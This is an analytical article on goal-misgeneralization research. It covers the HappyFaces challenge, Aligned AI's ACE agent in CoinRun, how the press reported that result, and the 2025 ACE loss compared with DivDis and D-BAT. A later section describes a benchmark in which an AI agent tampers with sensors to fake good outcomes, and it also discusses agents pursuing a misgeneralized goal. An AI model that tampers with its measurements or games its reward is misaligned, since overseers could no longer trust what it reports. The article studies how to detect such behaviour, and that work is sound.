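EffiSciences gave DivDis as the method to beat, reporting that it scored 97% on human_hair but only 64% when trained on part of human_age. The second figure is hard to interpret. Let $m$ be the share of matching images that a classifier gets right, and $c$ the share of conflicting ones. Because each kind makes up half of the set, the score is

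$$S = \frac{m + c}{2}.$$

A score of 64% could come from a weak age classifier that gets 64% of both the matching and the conflicting images right. It could also come from a classifier that gets every matching image right but only 28% of the conflicting ones, following the printed word instead of the face on the other 72%. The human_hair result is much less ambiguous, because a score of 97% requires at least 94% on the conflicting images.

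### What one score reveals

Suppose a team has trained one classifier that reads the words perfectly and another that judges ages perfectly, but doesn't know which feature is intended. If it submits the word reader's answers, $m$ is 100% and $c$ is 0%, so the score is 50%. The age classifier would have scored 100%. The team can therefore learn which feature is intended from a single score for either classifier.

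The classifiers don't have to be perfect for this to work. If a word reader is right about the word in a share $t$ of both kinds of image, it gets the age right in a share $t$ of the matching images and $1-t$ of the conflicting ones. These average to 50% whatever $t$ is, so any age classifier that clearly beats 50% will stand out. According to Challenge Data's *General documentation*, the platform splits each test set into two halves and returns the score on the public half after every submission. With about 35,000 images in that half, the standard error of a 50% score is only about 0.3 percentage points, so even 52% would be clearly above chance.

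A score can also help distinguish among more than two rules. A classifier that read the words perfectly would have scored 75% if the hidden rule had been either "looks old or is marked old" or "looks old and is marked old". A second submission could have told these two apart.

The arithmetic depends on the high mix rate. A perfect word reader scores $1-r$ at a mix rate of $r$, so it would score 90% if the mix rate were 10%. At that rate, the score would still identify the intended feature if both classifiers were good, but a word reader would beat a mediocre age classifier on the leaderboard.

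The returned score is a goal label by the definition used here, because the platform calculates it from the hidden ages of the people in the new images. EffiSciences allowed entrants to use the score, telling them that they could resolve the ambiguity by submitting several times to test different hypotheses. The leaderboard had much the same role as the person who answers a single question in Aligned AI's later plan for CoinRun.

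Challenge Data allowed two submissions a day, or nearly 700 between the opening and the final ranking on 15 December 2023. An entrant could have used these to tune a method as well as to choose a feature. According to Challenge Data's *Participant user guide*, the platform by default ranks each participant by the submission with the best public score. It would therefore have automatically selected the right classifier for anyone who uploaded the answers of both. The official ranking uses the other half of the test set, which the platform keeps private so that entrants can't gain by fitting the public images too closely. This doesn't stop entrants from learning the goal from the leaderboard, because age is the intended feature in both halves.

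The challenge's description stated that the task was to classify people by age, so entrants could learn the goal without the leaderboard. The description also mentioned the ambiguity. The challenge therefore tested only whether a method could list the second feature, not whether it could notice the ambiguity or choose the intended feature.

The ban on hand labelling was supposed to stop people from passing their knowledge of the goal to the classifier, but it was unclear what counted as labelling. In the comments on EffiSciences' announcement, someone asked whether it would count as manual labelling to take a network trained on ImageNet, pick out by hand the internal activations that seemed relevant to faces but not to text, and train a classifier on those. The organizers don't seem to have answered.

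The rule literally allows this, because nobody labels an image. But the person choosing the activations uses the knowledge that faces matter and words do not, and that choice could affect the answer on all roughly 35,000 conflicting images. Labelling a few dozen of them by hand might well have conveyed less information. Cropping the word out of a HappyFaces image raises the same problem, and a rule that bans only labels doesn't address either method.

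### The winners and the organizers' verdict

Challenge Data's *Winners of the 2023 season* (2023) lists Franck Zibi first, Jérémie Dentan second, and Louis Schweisthal and Thomas Duboudin joint third. It gives no scores, and no account of the winning methods seems to be public, although the programme for the Collège de France's *Presentations of the 2023 challenge winners* included talks by winners. So it is unclear how much anyone improved on 64%, or whether the winners found age through a general method or through repeated use of the leaderboard. Zibi also came first, once jointly, in four of the season's 12 other challenges, on subjects from rainfall to share prices, which suggests great skill at such contests but not necessarily a new idea about ambiguous goals.

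EffiSciences had run the contest mainly to teach, and it also served as an assignment in an AI course. In October 2022, EffiSciences and 42 AI had already held a hackathon on the same topic. About 150 students took part, and Stuart Armstrong gave a talk. In *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet judged the two events by how many students went on to work on AI safety, and counted three who had become highly involved. They thought this was too few for the time and money spent, about €12,000. They would have preferred to hold a "thinkathon" about the risks of AI, so that students didn't spend their time on PyTorch, the programming library used to build their classifiers.

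## Aligned AI's CoinRun result of September 2023

In September 2023, while the human_age challenge was still open, Aligned AI announced a result in CoinRun itself. Its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is a diversification method like DivDis. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier work applying diversification to reinforcement learning. Their best agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels with moved coins, while an ordinarily trained agent got it in 59.13%. The best agent received no rewards from the new levels, but it relied on a person to choose between two candidate goals.

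### From 50 explored levels to a chosen reward

HappyFaces entrants only had to sort images. In CoinRun the agent has to act on the goal it infers, so ACE had to produce reward functions that could guide further training.

Armstrong and colleagues began with ordinary training on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end. They gave their standard agent 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, as Langosco's team had done. They trained the ACE agent on the same kind of level, but don't state whether it started as a copy of the standard agent. This stage supplied ACE's labelled data, which consisted of game states that had earned the reward and others that had not.

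Each state included two consecutive screens, because the character has momentum and a single screen doesn't show how it is moving. The shade of a grey bar along the top recorded the agent's action.

The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and saved the screens from its first 50 time steps in each level, for a total of at most 2,500 new states. It received no reward in these levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of the saved screens showed a coin, or how often the agent touched one.

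ACE compared these screens with the rewarded and unrewarded states from training and produced two candidate rewards, $R_0$ for reaching the right-hand end and $R_1$ for getting the coin. The team called ACE proprietary and did not publish the calculation behind this step. Two years later, Daniels and colleagues published a version for images and text.

To choose between the candidates, the agent can ask a person a one-bit question. It shows one image that scores highly under $R_0$ and one that scores highly under $R_1$, and the person picks the image that represents success. Armstrong and colleagues mostly describe this step hypothetically, as something the agent "could" do and an answer the person "would" give, although one caption describes it as part of the procedure. It is therefore unclear whether they asked anyone outside the team. This does not affect the score, since someone who knew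 the purpose of the game would presumably pick $R_1$. But it leaves open whether people find such pairs of images easy to interpret when the goals are less familiar than collecting a coin.

After $R_1$ was chosen, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using $R_1$ in place of the game's own reward. This was one two-thousandth of the original training. Under Langosco and colleagues' published settings, the agent learns from at least 16,384 time steps at a time, so 100,000 would allow about six rounds of learning at most. If Aligned AI used similar settings, the agent must already have had nearly all the skills it needed, and the new reward only had to change what it used them for.

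The team also trained a prudent agent, which skips the query and maximizes the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$.

### The scores and the "four-fold" improvement

The table gives the share of 50,000 test levels in which each agent got the coin. The rightward mover is Aligned AI's crude baseline program.

| Agent | Reward used for further training on the new levels | Coin reached | Gain over rightward mover |
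|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward mover | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent agent | Average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent with the one-bit query | $R_1$ | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". They are comparing gains over the rightward mover, which were 16.20 points for their agent and 3.63 for the standard agent, a ratio of about 4.5. The success rate rose by 12.57 points, or about a fifth. The share of levels in which the agent missed the coin fell by nearly a third, from 40.87% to 28.30%.

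Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, because an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in more than half of the levels. But the ratio depends heavily on which baseline one subtracts. For a baseline of $b$ per cent, it is

$$\frac{71.70-b}{59.13-b}.$$

This ratio is 1.2 if $b$ is zero, 2.4 if $b$ is 50, 4.5 at the team's own 55.50, and 12 if $b$ is 58. The rightward mover is a rather weak baseline because it doesn't try to avoid monsters or lava. A competent player that cannot see the coin would be a better one. Shah and colleagues' agent did hardly any better than such a player. If the same were true here, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous, even though the new agent would be no better. The 12.57-point difference is a more useful summary because it doesn't depend on $b$.

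Nobody told the prudent agent which goal was right. It scored 6.29 points above the standard agent and 6.28 points below the agent with the query, almost exactly halfway between the two. Suppose someone had answered the query at random, and an agent trained on $R_0$ would have scored about the same as the standard agent. The average score would then also have been about 65.4%. So the prudent agent collected coins about as well as guessing the goal would on average, as the symmetry argument might lead one to expect. Its advantage over guessing is that it avoids the case where the guess is wrong and the agent ignores the coin altogether.

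One might expect an agent that values both goals to do better than that, by getting the coin and then carrying on to the right-hand end. But in the ordinary game, touching the coin ends the level. If that was also true in these tests, an agent that wanted both rewards had to go to the right-hand end first and then come back. Suppose it is standing next to the coin, with probability $u$ of reaching the end safely and probability $v$ of then getting back. Taking the coin now earns half a point, since the agent maximizes the average of the two rewards. Passing it earns, on average,

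$$\tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 uv = \tfrac12 u(1+v),$$

which is more than half a point whenever $u(1+v)$ is greater than 1. With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$, the prudent choice is to run past the coin, even though the agent will then get it only 45% of the time. Some of the prudent agent's misses may therefore be the correct behaviour for the reward it was maximizing. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often it reached the right-hand end, which would help to show whether it was really pursuing both goals.

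### How strong the evidence is

Luck in the choice of test levels cannot explain these differences. For a success rate of 71.70% over 50,000 levels, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.717\times 0.283}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.002,$$

or 0.2 percentage points. The error on the difference between two agents is about 0.3 points, so the gain of 12.57 points is some 40 times larger than the noise.

It is harder to tell whether a second attempt would produce a similar agent. Armstrong and colleagues give one score for each agent, with no error bars and no mention of repeated training runs. Testing one trained agent on 50,000 levels measures that agent very precisely, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained another. Chance affects both the first round of training and the choice of which 50 levels to explore. With a different 50, ACE might have found a less useful pair of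 candidate rewards.

Both earlier teams had repeated the original CoinRun experiment over ten runs, and Langosco and colleagues put a run at about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so a few repeats would not have taken very much computing time. The later tests on images also suggest that the variation can be large. When Daniels and colleagues ran ACE on the original Waterbirds pictures, one setting scored 53.9% on its worst combination of bird and background, with a spread of 12.8 points either way, while another scored 70.9%, with a spread of only 2.3. Those tests used classifiers rather than game-playing agents, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a spread of 12.8 points would be as large as the whole gain in CoinRun.

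Another gap is the lack of a ceiling. Nobody knows how often an agent would get the coin on these levels if it had trained on moved coins with the true reward. Even an agent that cares only about coins will sometimes fall into lava. Let $c$ be the percentage that such an agent would reach, and suppose that the agent with the query seeks the coin in a share $w$ of the levels and behaves like the standard agent in the rest. Then

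$$w=\frac{71.70-59.13}{c-59.13}=\frac{12.57}{c-59.13}.$$

If the ceiling is 100%, $w$ is 31%, and the agent still runs past the coin in most levels unless it happens to hit it. If the ceiling is 80%, $w$ is 60%. If the ceiling is 72%, $w$ is 98% and the problem is practically solved. This model is crude, since some levels are harder than others, but it shows that whether the word "solving" in the paper's title is accurate depends heavily on the ceiling, which the team did not measure.

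Langosco and colleagues did train agents with true rewards on moved coins, but their results can't fill the gap because they used a different measure. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and went on to the end of the level, and they measured deaths and getting stuck separately, on levels from training. Aligned AI counted only whether the agent got the coin. That is a reasonable way to score an agent, but it doesn't separate the agent's goal from its skill, because an agent that dies on its way to the coin gets the same score as one that ignores it. The Aligned AI team noticed that its figures looked quite different from the earlier ones and asked one of the earlier paper's authors, who confirmed that the baselines differed and considered the new scoring reasonable.

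The ACE agent trained for an extra 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, while the standard agent had no further training on such levels. Some of the gain might come from familiarity with the new levels, such as learning what to do at a right-hand wall with no coin beside it. A fair comparison would give the standard agent the same extra practice with $R_0$ as its reward. If it stayed at about 59%, the whole gain would be due to $R_1$.

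The prudent agent's score is a partial check on whether extra practice explains the gain. Armstrong and colleagues don't state whether this agent had the same amount of extra practice as the agent with the query. If it did, practice cannot account for the 6.28 points between them, which are half of the total gain. Such short practice also seems unlikely to have produced the other half by itself, since the agent had already played for 200 million time steps.

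The best evidence that the agent seeks the coin comes from recordings of individual levels. In one, the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin in a situation where the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall. Neither better survival skills nor a habit of moving right would make an agent turn back.

Another level has monsters near the coin. The standard agent stays at the left and never gets past them, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the monsters no longer matter once the agent has its reward. This explanation is plausible, but the recording is weaker evidence because an agent that had only become less cautious might have hit the same coin on its way to the right.

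Two recordings show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. The team could have counted the levels in which the agent passed the coin and came back for it. They could also have made the coin invisible, as in the original experiment, which would have needed no further training. If the ACE agent's score then fell to about 59%, the improvement would have to come from seeking the coin. If the score stayed near 72%, the agent would be covering more of the level.

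### What the press reported

In its press release, Aligned AI described itself as the first to "surpass" CoinRun, but it gave no scores, and the moved-coin test has no pass mark. It wrote that ACE notices the changes in the new levels and works out that it should go for the coin, "just as a human would". It did not mention that a person chose the goal. It also listed "discern the correct goals without human intervention" among the things that AI systems could not do without better generalization. The only agent in the paper that worked without human intervention was the prudent agent, which scored 65.42% and never settled on a goal.

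*Fortune* covered the result on 28 September in an article on the company's claim of "a major breakthrough in AI safety". Kahn (2023) gave the scores, rounded to 59% and 72%, and sensibly cautioned that the achievement still had to hold up in real-world testing. But his account differs from the paper in several places, and most of the differences make the result look stronger.

Kahn attributed the 59% to "the previous best AI software". In the paper, it is the score of the team's own standard agent, which had no protection against goal misgeneralization, so beating it does not mean beating a rival method. He also wrote that 59% was only about 4% better than an agent "performing random actions". That agent chose randomly among only three ways of moving right. An agent that chose randomly among all possible moves would presumably get far fewer coins.

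The magazine's description differs from the paper most importantly in how ACE chooses a goal. According to Kahn, ACE forms two hypotheses about its objective, tests which one best accounts for the new data, and repeats this until one fits. In the paper, a person makes that choice, and the symmetry argument shows that the new data could not have determined it. Armstrong and colleagues write in a footnote that the agent will "ultimately" be able to select the reward itself, but they leave this to later papers. The magazine's description may reflect that ambition.

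Kahn reported that ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it learned the correct objective. Armstrong told him that he had seen good progress with half as many, and that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which a system finds the right objective the first time it encounters something unlike its training. The paper contains no result for 25 levels. The 50 examples also don't include the 100,000 time steps of further training on levels with moved coins.

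That omission affects the article's main example, the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. In Kahn's account, the car's software had learned to detect crosswalks instead of pedestrians. A car in that position can't explore 50 similar streets, wait for a person to answer a question, and then practise. Kahn acknowledges that preventing the crash would have required zero-shot learning, which ACE had not achieved.

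The article also reported that Aligned AI had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and that a patent for ACE was pending. The pending patent may help explain why the company published its scores without the algorithm.

### Code, replications and later work

Langosco and colleagues released their altered game levels and training code, so anyone can train a standard agent and test it on moved coins. Reproducing Aligned AI's result also requires ACE, and the company does not seem to have released the code for its CoinRun agent. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

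The 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues makes a replication more feasible, though it still describes ACE as "patent pending". It cites goal misgeneralization as a reason for the research, but all its experiments use image and text classifiers, and it does not repeat the CoinRun test. Someone could try to adapt the published method by training it to separate rewarded game states from unrewarded ones. They would have to guess the settings Aligned AI used in 2023, so a failure would be hard to interpret, but a success would show that the published method is enough to find both rewards, whatever the company originally did.

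*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), by other researchers, uses the same training and test levels, but its agent asks for help during play whenever a measure of its own uncertainty is high enough. The researchers record how often each agent gets the coin and the percentage of time steps on which it asks for help. An agent is better if it gets the coin more often with the same amount of help.

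This would also be a useful way to present the ACE results, since they already include one agent that asks nothing and one that asks a single question. However, a mentor's help is not interchangeable with the answer to Aligned AI's query. A mentor helps with the agent's current situation, and the agent may need to ask again in the next level, whereas the answer to the query settles the goal for every later level.

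Armstrong and colleagues wrote that ACE should be able to solve many of the other test problems for goal misgeneralization and could scale to a full solution. Langosco and colleagues had already published several such problems, but nobody seems to have reported a score for ACE on any of them. One of these problems, a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, would suit ACE well because colour and shape both fit the training rewards.

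Their Keys and Chests game would be a more awkward test. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth having. In the test there are twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest. The training rewards already make it clear that only opening chests is rewarded, so there is no second reward for ACE to discover. Further practice on the new levels might cure the agent's bad habit, but finding several candidate rewards and asking a person to choose one would probably add little.

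## The algorithm as published in 2025 and what it assumes

In September 2025, Daniels and colleagues published ACE's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Their version sorts images and texts, so it may differ from the one Armstrong and colleagues used in CoinRun.

The central step is probably older than the CoinRun result. According to Prosecution Insights, a website that tracks patent applications, Aligned AI filed a patent application titled *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* in April 2023. One of its claims covers selecting the unlabelled examples on which the parts of a model disagree most, as the 2025 version does. Claims can change after filing, so this is only suggestive evidence about what the company ran in 2023.

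### How ACE chooses where to disagree

Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads on one network, and both heads learn to predict the labels. The methods differ in how they use the unlabelled data.

HappyFaces makes a convenient example. For unlabelled image $i$, let $a_i$ be the probability that the first head gives to "happy", and $b_i$ the probability that the second head gives to it. The heads can disagree in two ways. The first head may answer "happy" and the second "sad", which has probability $a_i(1-b_i)$, or the reverse, which has probability $(1-a_i)b_i$. The user decides in advance how many images of each kind to expect at a minimum. ACE then picks that number of images with the highest probability of the first kind of disagreement (the set $S$) and that number with the highest probability of the second kind (the set $T$). Training minimizes

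$$L_{\text{label}}(f_1)+L_{\text{label}}(f_2)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\left[\sum_{i\in S}\log\big(a_i(1-b_i)\big)+\sum_{i\in T}\log\big((1-a_i)b_i\big)\right],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the heads, $N$ is the number of unlabelled images, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the user sets. The part in brackets is the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use in their proofs.

Suppose the first head gives an image a 0.7 chance of being happy and the second gives it 0.4. The probability of the first kind of disagreement is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and if ACE selects the image, it adds −ln 0.42, or about 0.87, to the sum. Training can reduce this by moving the first head's output towards 1 and the second's towards 0. At 0.95 and 0.05, the image adds about 0.10. Images outside $S$ and $T$ add nothing, so the heads can agree on them without increasing the sum.

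This is a form of self-training, in which a model uses its own predictions as training targets. Self-training can reinforce early mistakes, and the heads have learned very little when ACE first ranks the images. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the minimum at zero and raise it steadily during training, so that the heads first separate only the few images on which they differ most. Raising the minimum gradually helped substantially when its final value was too high for the data.

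If the minimum is the same for both kinds of disagreement, swapping the two heads leaves the loss unchanged. The calculation therefore gives no basis for preferring either head, and somebody still has to choose between them.

### A thousand images at a mix rate of 10%

Suppose face and word conflict in 10% of 1,000 unlabelled images, with 50 smiling faces marked "SAD" and 50 unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". One head classifies the images perfectly by expression, and the other classifies them perfectly by word.

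If the user assumes a minimum of 10%, split evenly, ACE selects 50 images of each kind. These are exactly the 100 images on which the heads disagree. Both heads are fully confident on them, so the penalty is zero, its lowest possible value.

If the user assumes a minimum of 50%, ACE selects 500 images. Only 100 real conflicts exist, so in at least 400 of the selected images the face and word match and the heads correctly agree. If both heads assign a 99% probability to "happy" for such an image, the probability that they disagree in a given direction is 0.99 × 0.01, and the image adds about 4.6 to the sum. Together the 400 images add about 1,850, and this total grows without limit as the heads become more certain. Each image would add only 1.4 if both heads gave each answer a probability of one half, and nothing if the heads confidently disagreed, even though the face and word match.

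Daniels and colleagues proved the general result that the true pair of concepts has the lowest possible loss if and only if the assumed minimum for each kind of conflict is no higher than that kind's true share of the unlabelled data.

Setting a minimum for each kind of conflict can cause errors when one kind is much rarer than the other. In CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity photographs, the labelled pictures show only blond women and dark-haired men, and 98% of the conflicts in the unlabelled pictures are of one kind (presumably dark-haired women). At a mix rate of 50%, 1,000 pictures contain 490 conflicts of the common kind and 10 of the rare kind. A minimum of 10% is far below the actual rate of conflicts, but split evenly it selects 50 pictures of each kind, so at least 40 of those selected as the rare kind are false. For their lopsided datasets, Daniels and colleagues set a single minimum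 for both kinds together. They found that this choice significantly affected performance, and making it well requires some knowledge of how the new data conflict.

The theorem guarantees only that no other pair of heads scores better than the true pair, and others can score equally well. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training without any penalty has the same property, since two copies of the word reader fit the labels as well as the correct pair does. Similarly, if the true mix rate is 50% and the assumed minimum is 10%, the heads can reach zero by separating 100 of the 500 conflicting images and agreeing on the other 400. A low minimum is therefore safe, but the heads may learn little from it.

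The proof also assumes that ACE ranks all the unlabelled data at once. In the image and text experiments, the network apparently processed 64 unlabelled examples at a time. At a mix rate of 10%, such a batch contains 6.4 conflicts on average, but about 37% of batches contain five or fewer. If ACE selects six examples from every batch, it requires at least one false disagreement in each of those batches, even though the assumed minimum is exactly right for the data as a whole.

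### D-BAT and DivDis each fit one mix rate

ACE's penalty is close to that of D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains its models one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first model learns from the labels in the ordinary way and usually settles on the simplest feature that works. The second must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. In the notation above, its penalty is

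$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(a_i(1-b_i)+(1-a_i)b_i\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is again a weight. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models disagree in either direction. The main difference from ACE is that the sum covers every unlabelled image. With nothing left out, the true pair of concepts attains the lowest loss only if they conflict in all the images, a mix rate of 100%. In the example of 1,000 images, D-BAT would demand 900 false disagreements.

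Pagliardini and colleagues look for the rule that fits the training labels but disagrees most with the first model on the new data, because this gives a worst-case estimate of the first model's error. They assume that the intended rule also fits the training labels, so the error can be no larger than that disagreement. This is a sensible way to measure how badly the first model might be wrong, but the most different rule need not be the intended one. At a low mix rate it certainly isn't, because the intended rule agrees with the first model on most of the new images.

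They also proved that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simple case where colour and shape predict the label equally well and the first model has learned colour. The second model learns shape if the unlabelled data come from outside the training data and contain new combinations of colour and shape. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit always matched in training, then made the colours random in the test. Ordinary training got 12.3% of the test digits right, and the better of D-BAT's two models got 90.2%. On digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, D-BAT scored 73.3%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. D-BAT's score dropped to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

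These results depended on labels in the final step, when Pagliardini and colleagues used validation accuracy to pick the better model. The method is also slow, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) says that training models to disagree this way takes a lot of computation.

DivDis penalizes mutual information, so the true pair attains the lowest penalty only if the two concepts are statistically independent in the unlabelled data. If a share $u$ of the images fits the first concept and a share $v$ fits the second, Daniels and colleagues show that this happens at just one mix rate,

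$$r^*=u(1-v)+(1-u)v.$$

When each concept applies to half the images, $r^*$ is 50%, the figure usually given for DivDis. It can be quite different when the data is imbalanced. In CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 75%, the formula gives an $r^*$ of about 75%, which matches the mix rate, so the penalty on the correct heads would be almost zero.

### The experiments

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets. One was a toy grid of points. Two others joined images of handwritten digits to pictures, one using clothing and the other using cars and trucks. Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC used more realistic photographs. The last contained pairs of sentences, and a program could detect contradictions between them either from their meaning or from negative words such as "not". Each dataset had two features that always matched in the labelled data. In the unlabelled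 data, the team set the mix rate to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

They ran ACE with two assumed minimum mix rates, 10% and 50%. The 10% version beat every other method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. The 50% version did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts. Neither version of ACE was best at every mix rate, so its advantage depends on choosing a suitable minimum.

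D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues think this is because some of the datasets contain two features that are about equally simple. D-BAT needs its first model to rely on one feature, and if that model mixes the two, the second model has nothing clear to disagree with. The penalty weight may also have contributed, because D-BAT's inventors had found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective, while the comparison used weights between 0.01 and 0.3.

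The accuracy figures average over both concepts, and the team used the true test labels to match each head to a concept. As in HappyFaces, a method could score well without identifying the intended concept. The figures for the intended concept are therefore the accuracy a user would get by always choosing the right head.

The team tuned the learning rates and penalty weight without labels from the new data, choosing the settings with the lowest total loss on held-out data (the loss on labelled examples plus the penalty on unlabelled ones). For ACE, this total was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy. A lower loss on the labelled examples alone tended to go with worse test results. A model that relies on the easier feature can fit the labels perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the second head has learned a different feature.

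Another experiment used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which about 5% of the training images show a bird against the background that usually goes with the other type of bird. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs.

| Method | Birds | Backgrounds | Birds, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
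| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, 10% minimum | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, 50% minimum | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

About half of the Waterbirds test images show a bird on the wrong background, so the 50% minimum is correct. The 10% minimum also satisfies the theorem's condition, but it did hardly better than ordinary training on the worst combination of bird and background. This is the clearest sign that a minimum can be too low as well as too high.

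On birds, ACE with the right minimum and DivDis are too close to separate, given the spread in results. ACE's advantage in this table is in recognizing backgrounds. The training labels describe birds, so a head that classifies backgrounds perfectly is penalized on about one training image in twenty. ACE with the 50% minimum still reached 90.7%. When the team gave the second head background labels, all four diversification methods reached about 90% or more, and D-BAT's accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

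### Guessing the minimum

A user with new, unlabelled data will rarely know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with many different minimums and comparing the loss on held-out data. In the example of 1,000 images, the loss should stay roughly level up to a minimum of 10% and rise after that, because higher minimums force false disagreements. The user would choose the highest minimum before the rise.

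The loss indicated the true mix rate very strongly on the joined pictures and moderately strongly on the realistic photographs. But the procedure needs a threshold for how large a rise counts, and the team chose theirs after looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracy, so the procedure has not yet been shown to work without labels. They call the threshold ad hoc and want to see it tried on other datasets.

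The same difficulty would arise in CoinRun, where Aligned AI's agent saved at most 2,500 game states from 50 levels. If touching the coin ended a level, as it does in the ordinary game, only about 50 of those states, or 2%, could show the agent getting a coin. Unless many other states showed the agent at the right-hand end of a level with no coin there, either of the minimums from 2025 would have made ACE produce spurious disagreements. In that case, the company must have used a lower minimum, a different way of choosing examples, or a different algorithm.

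### Detecting faked measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem closer to AI safety, in which an AI agent acts and several sensors report whether the outcome was good. The sensors are always right in the trusted data, but elsewhere the agent may have tampered with them. "The outcome was good" and "the sensors all report a good outcome" therefore fit the trusted data equally well, much as "get the coin" and "go right" do in CoinRun.

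The benchmark assumes that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the concepts can conflict only when the readings are good and the outcome is bad. The team trained ACE to look only for that kind of conflict. When the two heads disagree, the one that answers "no" must be tracking the outcome, so nobody needs to choose between them. The developers supplied the assumption about tampering before training, and it identified the right head, as a person's answer did in Aligned AI's plan for CoinRun.

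They scored each method by how reliably it ranked real successes above faked ones, averaging over eight seeds. On the Diamond in a Vault dataset, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for contradictions between sensors. ACE did worse than that method on the Generated Stories dataset, but it beat DivDis on both. Because ACE did not use contradictions between sensors, it might still work against an agent skilful enough never to leave any. However, the setting favoured ACE, because the assumed minimum was 10% and about 10% of the untrusted successes were fake.

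### Disagreements about the wrong things

Daniels and colleagues name a second fundamental limit besides the sensitivity to the assumed mix rate, which is that the heads may disagree based on an unrelated feature while still doing well on the labelled data. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 new photographs are darker than any in the labelled set. One head could classify half of the dark ones as happy and half as sad, and the other head could do the opposite. Both would fit the labels, and with a minimum of 10% the penalty would be zero, although neither head had learned to read expressions separately from words.

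Pagliardini and colleagues had acknowledged a similar weakness in D-BAT, which fails when distinguishing new data from old is easier than learning a second useful feature. Daniels and colleagues propose one remedy, penalizing the network for representing the old and new data differently, to make darkness harder to use. They have not tested it with ACE.

Whether the heads find a useful feature depends partly on the network's inductive bias, and which network is best depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this with D-BAT on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They divided the categories into two groups of five, and the task was to predict each photograph's group. They then found two misleading rules that always gave the right answer on the training photographs. A simple fully connected network tends to learn one of these rules, and ResNet18,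 a network designed for images, tends to learn the other.

The team then changed only the unlabelled pictures. When the rule the simple network tends to learn was always wrong there and the rule ResNet18 tends to learn was wrong half the time, the simple network scored 89.2% and ResNet18 56.7%. When they swapped the two rules, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 77.0%. This is because D-BAT's first model learns the rule its network tends to learn, and a model that disagrees with it everywhere is correct only if that rule is always wrong. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to have a similar weakness but did not test this, and nobody seems to have tried the experiment with ACE.

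Training more heads and keeping the best one did not help when Benoit and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, using the second-best network for each method. D-BAT's accuracy on the worst combination was 57.1% with either two or five models. DivDis's fell from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five, and got worse as the number grew towards 64. These scores are for the best head each time, which someone would still have to identify. Choosing a network by its ImageNet accuracy would not have worked either, since the network with the highest accuracy did badly with both methods.

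Benoit and colleagues recommended that new methods adapt to the mix rate of the unlabelled data and be less sensitive to the choice of network. ACE partly follows the first recommendation, since the user can change the minimum, but does little to address the second.

### Related work in 2026

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an extension of ACE or an independent test of it. The closest recent work is *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that adjust themselves to unlabelled new data by becoming more confident in their answers. In five runs of one such method on blurred photographs, the final confidence was nearly identical but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so confidence alone evidently did not determine which solution the model reached.

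The proposed remedy adapts several copies of the model at once, pushes them to differ, and averages their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Like Aligned AI's prudent agent, it averages the candidates instead of choosing between them.

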